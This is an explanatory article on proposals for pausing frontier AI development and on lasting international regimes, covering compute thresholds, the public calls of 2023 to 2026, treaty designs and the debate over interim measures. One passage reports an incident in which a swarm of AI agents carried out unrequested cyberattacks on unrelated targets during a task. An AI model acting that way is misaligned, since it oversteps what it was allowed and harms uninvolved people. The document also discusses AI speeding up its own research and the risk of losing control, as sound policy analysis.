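# Interim pauses and lasting international regimes for advanced AI

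## What do a pause and an international regime for AI mean, and who has called for them?

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop or cap on building more capable AI systems, usually while leaving existing systems in use. An international regime for AI is a set of rules, institutions and checking procedures through which governments would oversee AI development for decades. Both ideas concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. They often appear in the same documents because many people who want a pause want to use it to build the regime.

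The best-known public call for a pause dates from March 2023, and several more statements followed in 2026. They differ considerably in what they would stop, but news reports have used the word "pause" even for some that call for something else.

### Training, compute and inference

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. Before training, those values are random and the network produces gibberish. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer's computers give the network a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the real one, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve that prediction. They repeat this for trillions of tokens. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model for particular tasks, for instance by having it attempt programming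 problems and reinforcing the attempts that work. Gains increasingly come from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's account of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review by experts from many countries.

Engineers can count this computation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, so training a network with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Inside Privacy, a legal blog summarizing the same international report, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

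An outsider can reach a similar total from the hardware. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieve 40 percent of that speed in practice, they need about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. That many chips fill large buildings and draw more than 100 megawatts of electricity. Ideas and talent leave no such trace, which is why many proposals focus on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, described total training computation as a good proxy for a model's power and suggested that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. The proxy is imperfect because better algorithms and post-training can raise a model's ability without a bigger pretraining run.

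Inference means running a model after it has been trained. It takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a thousand-token answer from the 500-billion-parameter network above takes 10¹⁵ operations, or about a second on one chip. Training takes vastly more computation than a single answer, but it happens once per model, while inference happens billions of times a day. A pause on training alone would leave chatbots running as before. But the same chips do both jobs, and an AI agent writing code for its successor counts as inference.

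### How a pause differs from a lasting regime

Diplomats speak of interim measures, restrictions that hold while negotiators work on something more lasting. A pause is one kind. The differences from a lasting regime look like this in outline:

| | Pause | Lasting regime |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Buy time for safety research, preparation and talks | Govern AI development for the long run |
| Duration | Months or a few years, or until some condition holds | Decades |
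| Scope | Usually narrow: new frontier models, often only their training | Broad: chips, data centres, training, inspections, and what happens after a breach |
| Legal form | Company pledge, national order or law, or an understanding between governments | Treaty or similar agreement, a standing institution, and national laws to carry it out |
| Who must comply | The few developers at the frontier | States, and through them every developer and large owner of chips, newcomers included |

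Actual proposals combine features of a pause and a lasting regime. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which made the idea of a pause famous, called for a six-month pause and for parallel work on measures including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of compute, an auditing and certification system, and liability for harm. The institute conceded a few days later that this work would take longer than six months.

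In *When AI builds itself*, which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world has verified limits on complex technologies before, citing the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. But the infrastructure and trust behind such arrangements took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark do not think AI leaves that much time. A six-month pause would end before a regime that needs years of preparation was ready, so someone would have to extend the pause, speed up work on the regime or put another measure in between.

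### Four things people call a "pause"

One way to tell the meanings apart is to picture the morning after an agreement takes effect.

In a full stop, frontier developers immediately halt all work on stronger models, including small experiments. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues for this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop the car rather than slow from 90 km/h to 50. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project also wants AI research and development to halt as soon as possible. He would use the halt to show China that the other side is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing,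 development would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

A cap lets a developer train any number of models as long as none exceeds a set size or ability, so companies far from the frontier can carry on as before. The 2023 letter proposed a cap in this sense, with OpenAI's GPT-4, then the strongest public model, as the limit.

Under a slower pace, developers keep building stronger models without a ceiling, but with compulsory waits or outside checks along the way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses "pacing" in this sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

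Under a power held in reserve, governments and companies work out in advance who would declare a stop, how each side would check on the others, and what would end it. They continue training until somebody invokes the power. This is the easiest of the four to accept because it barely affects developers at first, but for the same reason it does not delay development until someone uses it. The employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for the groundwork for such a power.

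### The public calls, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. Existing systems could stay on the market, and other AI research could continue. The letter has 31,810 signatures. No leading lab announced a pause, and when the six months ended in September, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

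The Future of Life Institute released its next big appeal, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement has no time limit or training threshold. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of the institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The count later passed 71,000.

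Even the signatories disagree about what to call it. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a requirement for adequate safety measures, as quoted in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Going by the text alone, it is a prohibition with two relaxation conditions, meaning stated conditions that end a restriction once someone has met them. The signatories did not say who would judge whether the conditions had been met. They also did not say which present-day work counts as developing superintelligence, so a lab could not tell from the sentence what to stop.

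The calls of 2026 are based on a more specific worry, that AI has begun to speed up AI research. If this went far enough, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, and progress could become too fast for people to understand or control the results. The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did during a baseline period, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives as March 2024 to October 2025. They tentatively guessed that AI assistance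 accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The figure is uncertain. Ben Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace the reasoning. A doubling at one company, on tasks with clear answers, falls far short of recursive self-improvement. Favaro and Clark report that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic now that its AI, Claude, writes so much of it. Still, METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

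On 4 June 2026, Favaro and Clark wrote that the world should have the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", though they did not ask anyone to stop at that time. They said Anthropic would expect to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In their view, a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to confirm that the others had. The parties would also need to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides disputes. They added that a company could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in the lead.

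Much of the coverage left out the condition. In Singapore, CNA's headline was *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), although the summary beneath it mentioned rules that everyone could verify. Fortune (2026) described the company as "urging an industrywide pause". In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had called on the major labs to slow down or temporarily pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* came closer, interpreting Anthropic to mean that frontier companies should be ready to slow down.

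On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that day and later 1,171, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They say that society may need "the option to buy time", that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the means to slow everyone together do not yet exist. Alina Maria Stan (2026) wrote in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement "is not a call to stop". Some signatories would go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, added a personal comment that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

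Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. He did want a slowdown now, because of the acceleration since the summer and an incident in which a swarm of AI agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks on unrelated targets during a task. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each frontier company with access like an employee's; common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, with government help; and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that coordination can be verified. Anthropic committed to the first step.

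He also said he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks today's models offer plenty to study, and that even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, but it doesn't apply to the regulators and auditing systems that the 2023 letter also called for, since work on those could have started without stronger models.

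Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), is the clearest case of a text that supports slowing AI development but opposes a pause. He calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He outlines US legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving AI (a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next), and a broader rule that capability must not run ahead of safety and security. Anthropic is trying some of these measures itself. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), the company has also put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. This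 is a small pause in the ordinary sense of the word, affecting one stage of one company's work for at least six weeks.

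## What kinds of lasting regime have been proposed?

Public calls for a pause mostly leave open what should come after it. Researchers have proposed six broad designs, which differ mainly in who has final authority.

| Design | Who decides | Who checks | What developers may do | What it needs from a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition until safety is shown | A US-China council | A technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors | Run existing models and train small ones | Nothing beforehand, since it begins with a halt |
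| National regulators under mutual inspection | Each government for its own companies, after bargaining with the others | The other side's auditors, and the public | Improve models slowly and in the open | A training halt while governments negotiate |
| International agency or certification | An agency sets standards and states enforce them through trade | The agency's auditors | Anything that meets the standards | Years to write standards and build up inspections |
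| Single joint project | The member governments | Members inside the project, inspectors outside it | Frontier work inside the project only | A halt at every rival lab, which then becomes permanent |
| Framework convention | A conference of member states | Nobody, until a protocol provides for it | Everything, until a protocol forbids it | Time to negotiate the first protocol |
| Deterrence without a treaty | Each state for itself | Intelligence services | Whatever rivals will tolerate | Nothing |

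### Prohibition until safety is shown

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition led by the US and China. Its members would ban training runs above a compute threshold, supervise medium-sized ones, restrict research on better algorithms and gather almost all AI chips in declared facilities. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. The ban would last until the parties judged development safe, which could take decades.

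An Executive Council would run the coalition. Its members at first are the United States and China, though it can expand. The council sets policy, adopts a budget that its members pay for, and approves challenge inspections, which are visits to a site where one party suspects another of cheating. It also appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, monitors their use, keeps a list of permitted training methods and proposes changes to the limits. Council decisions need consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A medium-sized training run needs written approval from a US inspector and a Chinese inspector, who must both be present at the data centre.

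The council also proposes amendments and adopts them by consensus. Other countries can submit recommendations, which the council may reject, and can attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as a protection against short-term pressure to loosen the limits, but it makes tightening them just as hard. A fixed limit becomes more permissive every year as algorithms improve, and a single veto can block a tighter one.

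The consensus rule also means that the council could not formally find the United States or China in breach unless that country agreed. In practice, each would rely on its own intelligence services and on the draft's "protective actions". These allow any party with credible evidence of a dangerous project to sabotage it, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its hardware. The council reviews such actions, but a party does not have to wait for its permission.

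MIRI has also published a version that gives other countries more say. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives every country one vote in an annual conference. Its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries elected by region. The council decides most questions by majority, so the United States and China could be outvoted. Scher and colleagues prefer the two-member council because it reflects who leads in AI and can change the rules faster. Under that arrangement, all other countries would accept limits on which they have no vote, at least at first.

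Critics doubt that a halt would last long enough to be worthwhile. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, which drew up the next design, says that even a well-run prohibition could collapse into another race within about a decade. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement might fail before alignment research is ready, but they answer that nobody knows how long the research will take, so the parties should prepare for a long halt, which they can still cut short. The AI Futures Project agrees that a prohibition is the better choice if the deal is stable and if building stronger models early on does little for safety research.

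The MIRI draft doesn't require a pause first, but it would have to take effect early. It mostly doesn't restrict the use of existing models, and Scher and colleagues warn that this works only if nobody has yet trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. Otherwise, governments would have to police inference as well as training. The speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic suggests this condition may not hold for long.

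### National regulators that inspect one another

The AI Futures Project published its proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year scenario and as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no world regulator, and all countries could verify what the others were doing, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

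Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the inspections in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing chips and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres. Each country could send auditors into the other's data centres and chip factories. Developers could keep building stronger models, up to a limit that both countries would raise at the same time.

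Governments would develop the rules through what Kokotajlo's group calls total research transparency. Companies would publish their training code, model designs and experiments, but not customers' conversations or the models' weights, the parameter values needed to run a copy. A government that objected to something it saw would raise it with the others, and they might agree on a ban. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at METR, gives a practical reason to want this. METR had to assess AI companies by questionnaire, justify each question in advance and wait for answers that lawyers and press officers had reviewed. With open research, outsiders could examine the work directly. The researcher also admits that such openness would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and much of the US lead over China, and expects a weaker system built on outside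 auditors.

Plan A would begin with a pause in which companies stopped all new training runs while governments negotiated the joint rules. Alexander writes that the monitoring equipment for data centres would take one or two years to get ready, so the pause would have to last about that long or rely on cruder checks.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, criticises the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes between governments. In the scenario, countries ban a practice if most of them consider it unsafe, with votes weighted by "bargaining clout". If bargaining fails, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal. The essay compares this to a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and points out that governments normally sign agreements to replace this kind of contest with a procedure, as they did with dispute settlement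 at the World Trade Organization.

A Plan A co-author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure, but thinks that even without one, openness combined with mutual vulnerability is a significant improvement on the present. That may be right, but it doesn't address the essayist's further point that any procedure acceptable to Washington will tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and vice versa. If the two sides can't agree, the ban stays in force under the MIRI draft, while under Plan A the disputed practice continues until one side gives way or makes a threat.

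Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can reveal a breach but can't give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders and relative power change. The parties would also have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the other side's first declaration of its chips.

The design assumes competent national regulators, and most countries don't have them yet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers twenty jurisdictions outside the two superpowers. Most of the bodies that oversee AI there are older regulators that have added AI to their work. Only nine are dedicated to AI, and none, including the EU's AI Office, has an explicit duty to monitor compliance with a prohibition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a domestic regulator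 has legal authority over companies at home but limited reach abroad, so mutual inspection would need a separate agreement.

In a looser version of this design, countries regulate side by side and borrow each other's ideas without inspecting anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that the United States learn from parts of China's regulatory and technical systems, such as its labelling of AI-generated content, while rejecting its controls on speech. This could make later talks easier because officials would understand each other's rules, but it gives neither side any assurance about what the other is training.

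### An international agency with trade behind it

Two papers from 2023 set out early versions of an AI agency. Lewis Ho and colleagues compared four possible institutions, including one that would set international safety standards and monitor whether countries follow them. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organization that certifies countries rather than companies. Its auditors would check whether a country's own regulator enforces the common standards. Member states would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries and would not sell those countries advanced chips. A country would have to join to keep its access to markets, much as an airline can fly abroad only if its home country meets aviation standards.

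In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of the AI summits and the cooperation between national safety institutes. It would first develop standards and share the benefits of AI among its members, and only later inspect data centres. He also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, an equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for advanced chips. US allies would build it on their existing export controls, without China, and use access to chips to encourage countries to join the agency.

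This leverage works best on countries that need both foreign chips and foreign customers. It works poorly on the United States, which controls most of the compute, and is weakening on China as the Chinese chip industry grows. Certification could therefore hold back newcomers, but the United States and China would have to reach some other arrangement between themselves.

Scher and colleagues have a more basic objection to letting an agency approve frontier development at all. Nobody knows how to align very advanced AI, they write, including regulators and international standards bodies. No test can detect whether such a model is aligned, so an inspector could not certify that it is. Trager and colleagues' version partly avoids this problem because its auditors judge whether a country's oversight works, not whether a model is aligned. They could check that a regulator reads companies' reports,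 tests their security and has the power to stop a training run. Such a certificate would be useful, but it would not show that the country's models were safe. An agency could also refuse approval to everyone until better tests exist, which would amount to a version of MIRI's prohibition.

Experts at a February 2026 workshop concluded that enforceable international limits need agreed thresholds, the means to verify them, and a diplomatic coalition, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. None of the prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions takes effect at a defined level of AI capability. To verify compliance, supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal launched in 2025, want independent evaluators to test systems before release, and an international body with the power to audit and certify compliance. None of the twenty jurisdictions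 has adopted these measures.

Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed on its model for inspections only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. If an AI agency took as long, it would need a very long pause or several interim measures in a row. But the arms control agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and intelligence, so an AI agency could start with what its members can observe without on-site inspections.

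### A single joint project

Governments could also put all frontier development into one shared laboratory. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed this in 2023 as the Multinational AGI Consortium. Its members would ban the development of advanced AI everywhere else. With no rivals to race against, the consortium's scientists could stop whenever a result worried them.

Some proposals for a joint project leave out the ban. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a group of "bridge powers", states outside the two superpowers, could pool their resources to build frontier models. The aim is to reduce their dependence on others, since the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute. Such a partnership might protect its members' sovereignty and economies, but it would add another competitor at the frontier and would not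 limit development.

The version with a monopoly worries people for the opposite reason, because whoever controls the laboratory could end up controlling everything else. A commenter on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that any plan that avoids concentrated power could be replaced by one that is identical except that it hands the power to whoever carries it out, and that those people have every reason to switch. The commenter was writing about Plan A, but the argument applies even more strongly to a single laboratory. One of Plan A's authors answered that concentration comes in degrees and that a consortium of several governments, some of them democracies, is far less bad than one dictator. Scher and colleagues make a similar comparison with the present course, on which they expect between one and ten people at a private company to control the first superintelligence. A joint project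 might therefore be better than a private monopoly, but it would rule out what Plan A's supporters want, which is for many companies in many countries to have comparable AI.

A pause would have to come before a joint project, since the project cannot be the only one while rival labs are still training models. A joint project could also be a way to end a prohibition. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban they propose.

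### A framework convention with later protocols

Diplomats often begin with a framework convention, an agreement without binding limits. States accept a general aim, set up a secretariat and a regular conference, and promise to exchange information. Binding limits come later in protocols, which each country can choose to join. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a convention like this for AI in 2024.

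The best precedent is the ozone treaties. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985 without committing to cut ozone-depleting chemicals, then agreed to binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol thirty months later. Climate diplomacy is a discouraging example. The framework convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which set no emissions limits for developing countries and which the United States never ratified. A government that wants to look active without restricting its companies could sign an AI convention and then spend years negotiating binding limits.

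Supporters can reply that a convention is easy to join and gives governments a forum for acting once they feel they must. This approach worked for ozone, where a few companies made most of the harmful chemicals and substitutes were within reach. Frontier AI also has few producers, but a country that stops developing it has no substitute, so the success of the Montreal Protocol probably makes the approach look more promising for AI than it is.

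A protocol on superintelligence would also have to be broader than most, covering the research and training that lead up to it, because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which states added to an existing weapons convention, as a precedent for prohibiting a new technology early. But that protocol bans the weapons' use and transfer and, as they point out, does not try to stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. A pause could keep frontier AI roughly where it is while diplomats work out where to set the limit. Without a pause, they might agree on a limit that developers had already passed.

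### Deterrence without a treaty

The last proposal does not require a treaty. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce AI capable of dominating them, perhaps with a cyberattack and in the extreme case with missiles. If every government expects this, they argued, none will openly try to build superintelligence. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see some of what happens inside them. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists.

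Nuclear deterrence works partly because both sides know that radar can detect a launch. The LessWrong essayist asks readers to imagine that the only warning came from a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, who thought the missiles "might have been launched". The essay criticises Plan A's threat to destroy data centres, but the problem is worse in this regime, which has no on-site inspectors. A state might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. It might also use AI as an excuse to cripple a rival's economy.

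Openness about data centres is the natural remedy, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend it. But two governments that show each other their data centres and agree on what would count as a provocation have already taken large steps towards a treaty. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* goes further, combining the threat of sabotage with an international organization that controls compute. The MIRI draft starts from a treaty and writes the threat into it, and Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it more effective and helps prevent abuse. Deterrence is therefore compatible with most of the other designs, which fall back on it when a powerful state breaks the rules. Deterrence can begin without a pause, though a pause would reduce the pressure to strike early.

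### What exists in 2026

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only international treaty on AI that is meant to bind its parties. It opened for signature in September 2024 and aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Canada, Japan and Israel have also signed, and the European Union ratified the convention in May. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The Dutch government's treaty database lists a ratification date for the EU but no date of entry into force (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

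The convention cannot limit frontier development. It largely exempts research and development on systems that are not yet in use, and excludes national defence. It requires each party to consider whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban, but leaves the decision to that party.

The United Nations General Assembly created two newer bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members who summarize the evidence on AI's risks and benefits for governments, without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, scheduled to begin in Geneva in July 2026. Neither can limit development, and both deal only with civilian AI. The panel could still help a later regime by giving governments a shared account of the danger, one of the functions Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023.

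Nine countries and the European Union founded a network of national AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China. The institutes compare methods for testing models and run joint exercises. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Belfield sees it as one possible starting point for the agency he proposes, but the network has no power to stop a training run or a model release.

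## Does an interim measure make a lasting agreement more likely?

Several of the designs above need years of preparation. A pause could provide that time, but governments would have to use it. They might instead relax, quarrel over when to resume, or use up their goodwill on a stopgap. People on both sides of this dispute cite past interim measures, and states and scientists have tried enough of them to check some of these claims.

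Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, compared twelve past moratoria to find out whether a moratorium would help with climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the global climate. They sort moratoria by purpose. A risk-management moratorium gives experts time to assess a danger and devise controls. A bargaining moratorium helps negotiators by suspending activities each side is tempted to pursue during the talks. A principled-conflict moratorium is a partial victory for people who consider an activity wrong in itself and would have preferred a ban. Calls for an AI pause draw on all three purposes, and a pause that serves one well can serve another badly.

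### Arguments for pausing first

The simplest argument for an interim measure is that it would give negotiators more time. They would have to settle what counts as a training run, who may enter a data centre and what happens after a breach, and they are unlikely to do that in the few months between one generation of models and the next.

A pause also keeps the situation from changing while countries negotiate. Herzog and Parson give an example from the Gulf of Mexico. In the 1990s US companies were learning to drill in very deep water near an area that neither the United States nor Mexico controlled. Mexico's state oil company could not drill that deep, and Mexicans feared that US wells would drain shared reservoirs from the other side. In 1997 the United States announced that it would lease no tracts in the area until the two countries had a deal. This only delayed US leasing. In 2000 the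 two countries signed a treaty that barred both from drilling in a strip along the new boundary for at least ten years, and in 2012 they signed a fuller one on joint development.

Mexico's problem would be worse in talks on AI. A country that pulled ahead during the talks would want better terms, and the limits in the first draft could be out of date by the time the agreement was signed.

Starting with a simple pause also lets the parties learn whether their monitoring works and how burdensome compliance is before they commit themselves for decades. Under a pause, inspectors mainly have to establish whether anyone is carrying out a large training run, whereas under a lasting regime they have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work, which is much harder.

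Finally, a pause changes what counts as normal. The burden of justification moves from governments that want to stop training larger models to anyone who wants to resume. For example, France faced protests around the world when it broke its own moratorium on nuclear tests in 1995, and it soon returned to the moratorium.

### Arguments against

An interim measure can remove the pressure that produced it. In 1994 the members of the World Trade Organization could not agree on whether to allow "non-violation complaints" about intellectual property, meaning complaints about conduct that breaks no rule but deprives another country of a benefit it expected. They adopted a five-year moratorium on such complaints and signed the rest of the agreement. According to Herzog and Parson, they then extended the moratorium repeatedly without any substantive discussion. The moratorium saved the larger agreement,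 but most members were content with it and had no reason to negotiate further. An AI pause would encourage the same behaviour in any country that liked its frozen position, most likely the country in the lead.

A pause may also weaken the political will for a lasting agreement. Legislators who have fought for a pause can tell voters that they have dealt with AI, and may not want to fight for a treaty as well. If the pause comes early and nothing terrible happens, many people will conclude that it was pointless, and they will be harder to persuade when the danger is greater.

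A pause might also never end, because governments find it easier to renew a restriction than to take responsibility for lifting it. Or it might collapse, and governments might conclude from that one failure that even a better agreement on AI can't work. Guarding against one of these risks makes the other harder to avoid. A fixed end date makes the pause less likely to become permanent by accident, but gives a government that dislikes it a date to wait for. If the pause lasts until all parties agree to lift it, a single reluctant party can keep it going for decades.

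### The debate of September 2023

Both sides first set out their case in full during a week of debate on an AI pause, six months after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. The Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, held the debate.

In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim argued for a moratorium but against an immediate, temporary pause. He wrote that nobody could monitor such a pause, and that a halt by a single company or country would mainly help the least responsible developers. He wanted governments to start with steps they could take alone: make developers register models larger than GPT-3, enforce existing laws when people misuse AI, and set a timetable for an international moratorium.

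He also proposed that every country immediately pass a law to take effect in 2025. It would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator, which did not yet exist, had reviewed it. Normally a government can keep developing AI while it drags out negotiations, but under this law delay would lead to a ban. No country with an AI industry passed the law. Its weakness is that most such countries would have to pass it together, which is close to the agreement it was supposed to bring about.

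Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, expected campaigners to win a pause only in some Western countries, since any country could grow rich and powerful by refusing to sign or by cheating. The least cautious researchers would then work, perhaps remotely, for laboratories elsewhere. As those laboratories caught up, the pausing countries would face pressure to resume all at once, and by then the debate would have become a culture war with little connection to safety research. The restart could be sudden because compute would accumulate during the pause, an effect known as hardware overhang. Belrose also thought a pause would harm alignment research, which advances by testing methods on real systems, because researchers would be limited to GPT-4 and weaker models.

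In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Manheim wrote that Belrose had argued against a straw man, a temporary pause with nothing after it. Manheim said he had proposed a stopgap that would lead to stronger international regulation. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap does not make a global agreement follow. If no agreement followed, would the stopgap be worse than doing nothing?

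Manheim answered that efforts can fail in very different ways. He wrote that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly worked, and that even the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war, led to a huge change despite its failure. He could not think of many negotiations that had backfired. But he allowed that there was a stronger case for an objection Belrose had not raised, that one treaty can keep the world from getting a stronger one later. This is the objection most relevant to interim measures.

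Belrose opposed a global pause even if governments could achieve one. Belrose put the chance of global tyranny under a successful pause at roughly 30 to 40 percent, because somebody would need enormous power to enforce it, and the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1 or 2 percent. On those figures, a pause would add far more risk than it could remove. The same comparison can favour a pause for someone who thinks, as many of its supporters do, that alignment will probably fail. Manheim objected that the tyranny estimate lumped together an ordinary treaty with inspections and a world body with its own military powers. Belrose gave some weight to the ordinary treaty but thought it probably wouldn't be enough.

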